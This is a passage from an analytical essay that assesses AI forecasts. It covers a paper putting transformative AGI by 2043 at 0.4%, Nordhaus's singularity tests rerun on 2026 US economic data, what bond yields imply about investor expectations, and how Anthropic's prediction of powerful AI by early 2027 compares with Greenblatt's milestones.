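Several commenters on the forum where the authors posted the paper thought some of the preconditions were unnecessary. Robots are the clearest example, because AI could change the world a great deal through research, software and office work, and could pay people to do physical jobs. The authors answered that it would be odd to say machines had automated all human work if everyone except the chief executive still had to go to work. That is fair under their definition, but it makes the forecast less relevant to anyone who cares more about AI's effects than about whether it can do every job. Without the robot condition, the forecast is 0.7%.

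Learning faster than people may not be necessary either. A developer can train one AI and copy it, whereas every surgeon has to be trained separately. Critics noted that AI was already normally trained in parallel, and that ten thousand copies practising at once could probably save most of the wait. The authors replied that some feedback is slow or expensive to get. Self-driving cars had needed years of real driving, and it is hard to imagine how an AI would become a great swimming teacher by practising on thousands of children at once. Removing this condition as well raises the result to 1.7%.

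A deeper objection is that most of the ten items are not strict preconditions. War, slow learning and expensive chips make AGI harder to build by 2043, but none makes it impossible. Suppose five problems each cause an independent delay of uncertain length. The chance that all five delays are shorter than average is 1 in 32, but the chance that the total delay is shorter than average is 1 in 2, since a quick solution to one problem can make up for a slow solution to another. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and very capable AI could get useful work out of clumsy robots.

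The paper partly allows for this. Its calculation of running costs lets better algorithms make up for worse hardware, and its 70% for war is the chance of avoiding a delay past 2043, whether or not there is a war. But it assumes that AGI, if it came at all, would come in the last few years before the deadline, when even a short delay would make it miss 2043. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2033, it could be delayed five years and still meet the deadline. The paper accepts that readers who expect AGI within five or ten years should greatly lower their estimates of the risks of delay. So the probabilities for war, pandemics and depression depend heavily on how easily AI meets the first five conditions.

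The risk from war also depends on how far chip production has expanded. If it has grown enormously, it probably relies less on factories in Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. When a critic pointed this out, Sanders agreed that the estimate might be too closely tied to where companies made chips in 2023.

The most important disagreement is over whether AI will speed up the work that remains. If it automates research on algorithms, chips and robots, success at the first condition raises the chances of almost all the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt this would happen before AI is transformative. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped to design better computers, but progress stayed gradual. They also argue that the world already has millions of clever people who don't work on AI because nobody pays them to, so adding artificial workers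 who cost as much as people would not change much. Far cheaper artificial workers would change a lot, but only after running costs had already fallen below $25 an hour.

### Too many routes

The paper lists five kinds of event that could delay AGI and none that could speed it up. One critic suggested three: a race between countries like the space race, a breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that pays for much more investment. If each had an independent 5% chance of bringing about AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise arrive too late, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. This would raise the forecast from 0.4% to more than 14%.

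An enthusiast can abuse this calculation by adding routes to inflate a probability, just as a sceptic can shrink one by adding steps. People can always think of more ways for something to happen, and 5% for each sounds too modest to dispute. Yet ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and fifty give a 92% chance. Enthusiasts rarely write out the calculation. More often they say that "there are many ways this could happen" and let the listener assume the total is large.

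The critic who proposed the rescues also acknowledged that a boom or a race is unlikely to save a project that would otherwise miss the deadline by decades. But even at 1% each, the three rescues would bring the total to about 3%, roughly eight times the original forecast. Any forecast as low as 0.4% is very sensitive to small chances the forecaster left out.

### The ten conditions in late 2026

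The estimate for running costs now looks the least accurate. The authors expected a dollar to buy 10 to 100 times as much computation after about 15 years. The number of useful answers a dollar buys has grown much faster, because developers have also learned to get the same results from smaller models. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of AI that performs as well as GPT-3.5 on a broad academic test fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

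Better models were also cheap compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company charged $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a model writing 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can type, produces 360,000 tokens an hour for $3.60. Reading ten million tokens of documents in the same hour, at $1.25 per million, brings the total to $16.10.

This doesn't fully meet the condition, which concerns an AI that can do nearly every job. The most impressive results can also cost much more. Running a thousand copies of such a model for an hour would cost $3,600, counting only the cost of output. But the paper gave only a 10% chance that AGI would need 10¹⁶ operations a second or less. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does about 2×10¹³ operations a second at that writing speed, which is one five-hundredth of that threshold. If AI can solve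 open problems in mathematics and do hours of software work with anything like that much computation, the brain is a poor guide to what most office work requires. For that kind of work, 16% looks clearly too low.

The figures for algorithms and learning speed also look low, though less clearly. Language models pick up the basics of law, medicine and programming in a few months of training. AI went from winning a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad for school pupils in July 2025 to helping a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The evidence from the paper's test cases is more mixed. By April 2025 the self-driving company Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in the United States, but only after 16 years of work. Radiologists were still in short supply. Nobody has yet shown that AI can quickly learn jobs where feedback from the physical world is slow.

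Robots have become cheap before becoming capable. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid at $20,000, a tenth of the paper's price limit. 1X planned to have an employee remotely control the robot for chores it could not do alone. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with the paper's threshold of 40 million a year. To reach that threshold by 2042, production would have to double about every year and a half. That is fast but possible for a new product, so 60% is still a reasonable guess.

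Demand for AI chips has grown faster than the authors thought likely. In a scenario they called aggressive, Nvidia's sales to data centres would keep growing by 50% a year, from about $16 billion in early 2023 to about $49 billion a year by late 2025. Nvidia sold $51 billion worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025 alone. Some of that growth came from higher prices, so the number of wafers grew less than sales did. The authors also doubted that anyone could raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a speculative project, but in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in four years. Those data centres still have to be built and powered, but the authors' 46% estimate now seems too low unless AGI needs far more computation than current models do.

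The five possible delays are much harder to judge. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, but they mostly require documentation and safety assessments. No government had stopped the development of advanced AI by December 2026. Companies can also slow themselves down, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The paper's 70% estimate concerns how governments will react when AI threatens most people's jobs, which has not happened yet.

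Three and a half quiet years hardly change the estimate for war. If a 40% risk by the end of 2042 were spread evenly, about 34% would remain, and the chance of avoiding a delay would rise from 70% to 74%. The change would be even smaller if the risk grows as AGI comes closer, as the authors expected. Chip production has become slightly less concentrated, since TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's advanced chips in Arizona. The estimates for pandemics and depression would barely change either.

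Changing the estimates that look wrong has a large effect. The replacement numbers in this table are only illustrations, and each row keeps the changes above it:

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms, learning speed and running costs each 80%, chips and power 70% | 8% |
| Combined chance of avoiding all five delays 75% instead of 38%, because AGI would arrive earlier | 16% |
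| Robots not necessary | 27% |

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can raise the forecast about twentyfold and still leave it below 10%, as the authors warned. Further increases come from accepting the critics' arguments about how the conditions are connected and which are necessary.

Transformative AGI could arrive in any year before 2043 and prove the forecast wrong, but nobody can confirm the forecast until then, and even then the result may reveal little about the method. Arrival by 2043 will favour a forecast of 10%, the low end of the judges' range, over the paper's 0.4% by 25 to 1, while non-arrival will favour the paper's forecast by only 1.1 to 1.

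## Testing for a singularity in today's economic data

Working backwards from a prediction can also produce signs to look for today. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, worked out what should appear in official statistics if computers were about to make growth accelerate, and then checked American data. He defines the singularity as the time when the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year.

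### How cheap computing could speed up growth

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, but this alone does not make the economy grow faster. Computing can't replace food, and most production still needs workers, energy and materials. Nordhaus argues that the effect on growth depends on how easily information technology can replace these other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much more of one input firms use, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1%.

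Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing per worker, so their spending on it rises by about 2.5% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only about 8% more, and their relative spending falls by about 2%. As computing keeps getting cheaper, its share of costs grows until it dominates the economy if the elasticity is above 1, but shrinks until further improvements hardly matter if the elasticity is below 1.

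Nordhaus uses a standard formula for growth:

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

K and L are again capital and labour, but A is now the productivity of capital alone, and α is capital's share of income. Suppose the workforce stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the amount of capital grows by 3%. With α at 0.3, output grows by 0.3 × 13%, or 3.9%. If α rises to 0.8 and the richer economy adds 15% to its capital each year, output grows by 0.8 × 25%, or 20%.

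In Nordhaus's simulation, growth speeds up even though computers never improve by more than 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to go "off the charts". Wages also soar, but workers receive a shrinking share of total income. Because the change takes decades, it should show up in economic statistics long before then.

### The results in 2015

Nordhaus ran seven tests, and the American economy passed two. One of the tests it failed was whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods that were getting cheaper fastest, which would raise average growth. The data showed a slight shift away from those goods, which reduced the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

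The other six tests looked for signs in production. Capital's share of income passed, having risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when this share reaches 80%, which at that pace would happen in about 2100, give or take 20 years. (Nordhaus's summary table gives 100 years from 2015 instead.)

Information technology's share of all capital also passed the test. Nordhaus's figures for information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, add up to 4.6% of private capital in 1960 and 10.1% in 2012. If the share kept growing at that rate, about 1.5% a year, it would reach 80% in about 2150. Nordhaus says only that this would take more than a century.

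Both dates come from continuing a past trend without any speedup, but the trend would speed up in a singularity. If information technology's share is now about 12% and began growing by 10% a year, it would reach 80% in about 2046.

In a 2017 revision, Nordhaus dropped the tests on wages and the price of capital and added two others. One tested whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, the most important number in the theory, is above 1. The evidence showed that it was close to 1, but not whether it was above or below.

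The other new test was whether official figures were missing a boom, as Google's chief economist Hal Varian had argued. If firms outside the technology industry were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, their own productivity should have risen unusually fast, but it had not. Free apps for consumers are harder to measure. Nordhaus had estimated in 2015 that their unmeasured value was about $135 billion a year, though his stated assumptions multiply out to about $400 billion. Even the larger figure would have added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over 20 years.

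### The same tests in late 2026

This table repeats the six production tests with newer figures. The new figures don't always measure exactly the same thing as Nordhaus's, but they are close enough to show a large change.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result in 2015 | Latest US figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | No: slightly slower since 1990 than before | No: 0.8% in 2025, after 1.5% in 2024 |
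| Capital's share of income rises | Yes: about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Yes: 47%, the highest since 1947 |
| Capital gets cheaper ever faster | No: 0.5% a year relative to wages in 2000–12, after 1.5% in the 1990s | No: computer prices are rising |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No: slightly slower than output | No: 2.7% against 2.6% in 2025 |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes: 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | Probably: investment in it is booming |
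| Wages grow faster | No: 1.1% a year in 2000–13, after 2.0% in the 1990s | No: 1.0% over the past year |

None of the verdicts has changed. The productivity row shows total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports average growth of 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% in the previous business cycle. But growth was just as fast in the 1990s and faster from 2000 to 2007. It also slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while AI was spreading quickly.

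Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, the same as its average since 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports faster growth in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 3.6%. But a single quarter is a noisy measure, and the bureau had just revised the previous quarter's growth from 1.4% to 2.1%.

In the same release, labour's share of output is 53.0%, which leaves 47% for capital and other income. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2096, close to his original date. But labour's share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), and at the average pace since then, capital's share would take another two centuries to reach 80%. GDN Online attributes the long decline in labour's share partly to weaker unions and globalisation, so even a record share for capital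 is poor evidence that machines are replacing workers.

AI's effect on investment is much clearer. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But the companies buying this equipment have yet to show that it will raise output much. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. This increase fails Nordhaus's test on the price of capital, though it happened because companies' demand for chips and computing power was so high.

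Much of the equipment comes from abroad. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US GDP growth. Statisticians subtract imports only because they have already counted the same machines as investment, so an imported server has almost no direct effect on US output until a company uses it to produce something.

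### What interest rates should show

Unlike national statistics, which describe the past, interest rates depend partly on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Someone who expects to be ten times richer or dead by 2040 has little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to persuade people to lend.

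A simple version of the standard formula shows both effects:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + δ

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With growth at 2% and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 8%. Uncertainty about the future can lower the rate, because cautious people save more.

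In a forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

There is a third possibility, which is that investors give AI a modest chance of transforming the economy. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for 20 years and then either continues at 2% or jumps to 30%. With the same values of ρ and γ, the real rate on a 30-year bond depends on the chance of the jump:

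| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The rate rises so slowly because the bond's price averages over both futures. In the rich future, the bond's payment is worth almost nothing to its owner, so a 10% chance of that future lowers the price by nearly 10%. Over 30 years, this adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly return. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures has about the same effect. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is almost certain, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 20% chance.

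Even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of today's goods, an extra dollar would matter less to people who already had plenty. But if AI invents a treatment that adds 20 years of life, people might want to save as much as possible to buy it.

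Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much interest rates depend on who receives the gains from advanced AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households with more wealth when the technology arrives will control more AI labour. Competition for wealth beforehand raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. The second model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), accounts for differences between households in another way. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero.

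### What bond markets did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond investors react to AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures yields on ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds, meaning the yearly returns that buyers get by holding the bonds until they mature.

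Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the average AI model release and were still lower six weeks later, whereas the simple theory predicts that good news about AI will raise yields. Some of the fall came before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Other economic news could have caused these changes, so the researchers repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also corrected for having tested many kinds of bond. A result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time for 30 days on either side, which is too high to rule out luck. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the longer windows overlap.

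Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad by checking whether the median date on Metaculus's general AI question moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, while the changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily have been due to chance. If faster AI progress lowers yields, a forecaster can't treat low yields as a sign that investors expect slow progress.

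Under a simple model with γ set at 2, the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, it lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. If every release had a lasting effect of that size, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points a year, or the estimated yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about three points. Both are hard to believe, so the simple model is probably missing something.

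Yields could fall even if investors expect faster growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible reasons. AI's profits may go mostly to shareholders, so the households that buy safe bonds may expect to be poorer. Wealthy owners may also save much of what they gain and put some of it into government bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that yields may fall because faster growth would help the US government repay its debts.

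*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a related study, gives some support to the first two. It compares releases of open models, which anyone can download, with releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields rose around the open releases and fell around the closed ones. One might expect this if open models spread the gains widely while closed ones concentrate them among shareholders, but other differences between the releases could also explain it.

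The National Memo reports that the ten-year US government bond yield has risen by about one percentage point over the past year, and that most people attribute the rise to AI spending. If a new belief in explosive growth or extinction caused the whole rise, investors would have gone from seeing no chance of either within ten years to seeing at least a 10% chance. But companies that borrow heavily to build data centres also push up interest rates, whether or not anyone expects a singularity. The article suggests that investors probably expect the US central bank to keep its own rates higher. The ten-year yield also includes expected inflation, which fighting with Iran may have raised by making energy more expensive.

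### When a missing sign counts

Faster productivity growth, the most important of Nordhaus's signs of a singularity, has still not appeared. Its absence is evidence against a coming singularity only to the extent that it should have appeared by now. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* treats the results as a failure of Nordhaus's model, in which growth speeds up gradually as computers replace other inputs over many decades. A different kind of singularity might not produce the same signs.

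One reason for a delay is that people take a long time to learn to use new technologies well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around electric power, and the benefits took about 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics.

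Software shows the same problem on a smaller scale. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

An example shows how both increases could be right. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 go into writing code and 64 into deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing problems. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13. The release then takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more.

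The same arithmetic allows for a sudden change later. If AI could do 99 of the 100 hours almost instantly, the team could produce 100 times as many releases. Nordhaus similarly points out that going from two pilots to one on an aircraft doubles the flights per pilot, but going from one to none means the supply of pilots no longer limits flights. Someone who expects AI to take over the last human tasks quickly should therefore expect little warning from productivity statistics.

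A rough calculation suggests there might be little warning. Output per hour grew 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so a new source of growth would probably have to add about one percentage point before anyone could distinguish it from normal variation. An automated sector that doubled every year, like the one in Christiano's example, would add that much once it made up 1% of the economy, and it would make up 10% less than four years later. If it doubled every three months, it would grow from 1% to 10% in under a year, perhaps before the bureau had published the annual figures.

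If AI needs decades to spread through the economy, weak productivity growth in 2026 is poor evidence of how capable AI is, but a singularity by 2030 is also less likely. A forecaster who expects one by then has to explain why the barriers that slowed the adoption of electricity, and that still limit software releases, would suddenly disappear.

Markets can't settle the matter either, because investors may be wrong. Usually, someone who spots a mistake in prices can profit from it, which helps correct it. A person who expects AI to raise interest rates could borrow cheaply for 30 years or bet against long-term bonds. But as Sempere noted of such bets, winnings are worth less if everyone is rich and useless if AI kills everyone. The bet pays well mainly if other investors change their minds before either happens, and it loses money if they take too long. Judging by the bond studies, it could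 also lose money even if investors do come to expect transformative AI.

The effect of the missing acceleration on a forecast therefore depends on the kind of singularity the forecaster expected. Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity by 2040 a 20% chance before looking at the productivity figures, and is sure that growth would look normal today if none were coming. If a singularity by 2040 had a 90% chance of making productivity accelerate by 2026, seeing no acceleration lowers the forecast to about 2%. If that chance were only 30%, because most of the change would come in the last few years before the singularity, the forecast falls only to about 15%.

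## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

A forecast for 2040 can wait years for its first signs, but one due within months can't. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy. In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would have four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering
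- the use of every interface open to a person doing digital work, such as text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
- the ability to reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This covers the whole of 2027, and "could" makes the claim almost impossible to prove wrong. But in the same document, Anthropic stated that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anyone scoring the forecast first has to decide which of these statements to treat as the forecast.

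### Greenblatt's version

Ryan Greenblatt chose the strongest wording in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025 by the AI safety organisation where he works. Anthropic had given no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. He also drew on *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which describes millions of copies of the AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt concluded that powerful AI should be able to:

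- do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would have done it
- do virtually all the remote work in scientific research and development at any one company, in most of the relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI was obviously not capable of any of these by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since he reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year.

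This is much easier to check than a comparison with Nobel Prize winners, but an AI that could do all AI research and still couldn't replace most accountants would neither fulfil the forecast nor clearly falsify it. Greenblatt treats the ability to do all AI research as the minimum, partly because employees of AI companies should be able to tell fairly easily whether they still have anything to do. His test leaves out Anthropic's fourth property, the control of physical equipment. A secret system would count, because the test concerns what AI can do rather than what companies have released.

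### Working back from March 2027

Checking the forecast in July 2027 would be too late if powerful AI arrived that March, so Greenblatt worked backwards to find what should happen in 2026 if the forecast was on course. He had to write these markers himself because he knew of no predictions from Anthropic for the months in between, apart from some remarks by Amodei about code.

He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI of roughly this ability appears in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world had got about as far as the scenario had by June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each step could take only 17/27, or about 60%, as long. For example, the scenario's six months between automated coding and powerful AI shrank to about three and a half.

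Several markers concern how much AI speeds up a company's research engineers. A threefold speed-up means AI is as valuable to the company as if those engineers did all their engineering work, including meetings and design, three times as fast, which is not the same as producing three times as much code.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If the trend continued, by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and 80% of the time at three-hour tasks. The markers required AI to do all research engineering by then.

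He also expected delays after AI became good at engineering. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires AI to beat the best ones at the hardest tasks. A few remaining weaknesses could take a long time to fix. Even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because research also needs other inputs, such as computing power. He thought one to four years might pass between automated engineering and powerful AI.

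A breakthrough could beat the trend, but Greenblatt estimated that breakthroughs that large happen about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of one in the 16 months before March 2027 was about 12%. It would also have had to be early and large enough to lead to powerful AI by then, so 6% is not unreasonably low.

### The markers against the record

The table splits Greenblatt's markers where one part came true and another did not.

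| Due | Marker | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Engineers 1.3 times as fast | Met |
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast | Unclear, probably met |
| March 2026 | AI usually completes day-long tasks | Unclear |
| March 2026 | People write very little code by hand | Met |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast | Unclear, probably met |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes two-week tasks, and nearly always those of a day or two | Missed by public models |
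| September 2026 | Engineers about 5 times as fast | Unclear, probably met |
| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks of many months and can replace a junior research engineer | Unclear, probably missed |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects that are easy to check | Mostly met, about six months early |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering | Not met so far |

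#### Speed

Greenblatt based the October 2025 marker on the situation at the time, so it was hardly a prediction. Anthropic's staff were then reporting that the company's models made them 20% to 40% faster.

The evidence for March 2026 comes from a survey by METR (2026), in which people estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR doubts the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

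Records of code are less subjective. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this increase made researchers more than twice as productive, if each line was as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. "More than twice" exceeds March's figure of 1.8 but could be above or below June's "almost 3".

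By October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which implies they were then about six times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar estimate without relying on employees' reports. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and she estimates that this requires researchers to be perhaps ten times as fast.

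Both figures are well above September's marker of five, so even if the true values are half as large, the marker was met or nearly met. But Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

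#### Working alone

The markers for independent work look much worse. Greenblatt guessed that AI could handle tasks inside a company only half as long as those in METR's tests. That would reduce METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to six hours, a little short of the working day that the March marker required. METR's margin of error was too wide to establish whether the model met that marker.

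The marker for June required two-week tasks, or about 80 working hours, which corresponds to 160 hours in METR's tests. The task length was 12 hours in February, so it would have had to double about once a month to reach 160. The second part of the marker called for tasks of a day or two. METR found in May that AI could complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time, which is about an hour and a half of working time by the same conversion.

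These figures come from models that outsiders could test, and Anthropic had stronger ones. But according to the Indian Express, people still directed the work in October and used AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This makes it unlikely that AI could do all research engineering by December, though it is less conclusive about a junior engineer's work.

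#### Large projects that are easy to check

One of Greenblatt's markers was met far ahead of schedule. He had suggested that in October or November 2026, AI would usually be able to complete enormous software projects if it could easily test the results. His example was rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch, with similar performance.

In April 2026 he reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that this was already often possible. He had given AI two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work, and it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth on its own. One of the resulting programs matched or beat a commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. Claude had also written a C compiler almost without help.

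These projects suit AI because it can write tests and keep correcting its program until the program passes them. Bad decisions do little lasting damage. Greenblatt had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the factor seemed to be around 20. AI did much worse on research that required good ideas, and he thought its judgment was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

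### "90% of the code"

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. This was the only dated prediction from Anthropic that Greenblatt could use, and people still disagree about whether it came true.

Whether Amodei was right that AI would write 90% of code depends first on whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, Greenblatt tested the more charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's code. Amodei had by then given the impression that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Greenblatt believed this was false, though a careful reader of Amodei's whole answer might have understood something closer to the truth.

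The second part did better on the same reading. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Cherny was right, "essentially all" came about two months early at Anthropic, even though the 90% probably came late. In June Amodei wrote only that AI was writing "most" of the code at major AI companies.

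AI's share also depends on what counts as code. In late 2025 AI probably wrote more than half of the code Anthropic kept, and a larger share of the short scripts that people use once and throw away. Including those scripts brings the overall share closer to 90% without making anyone's work more valuable. Greenblatt thinks the share of code is a poor measure for this reason. AI was already writing a large part of Anthropic's code when the company's staff reported being only 20% to 40% faster.

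### What Anthropic has said since

Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, repeated the forecast in September 2025. Amodei has since given later dates. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could arrive in one to two years, according to Dagens' *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*. That means between January 2027 and January 2028.

In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That error is modest over a decade, but the March 2025 forecast covered only about two years. A delay of a year or two would move the arrival of powerful AI to 2028 or 2029.

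In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate AI's ability to computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". This implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The middle of that range is about 11 months later than the middle of his original range, which he had given 15 months earlier. The forecast wait for powerful AI had therefore shortened by only about four months.

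In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks. If powerful AI arrives late, Anthropic could argue that it would have arrived on time without the delay. The forecast would still be wrong, because it wasn't conditional on there being no delay, and six weeks could explain only a narrow miss. According to Cotra, Anthropic also told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That threshold requires progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, which is a much lower bar than powerful AI.

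### How much a missed marker should count

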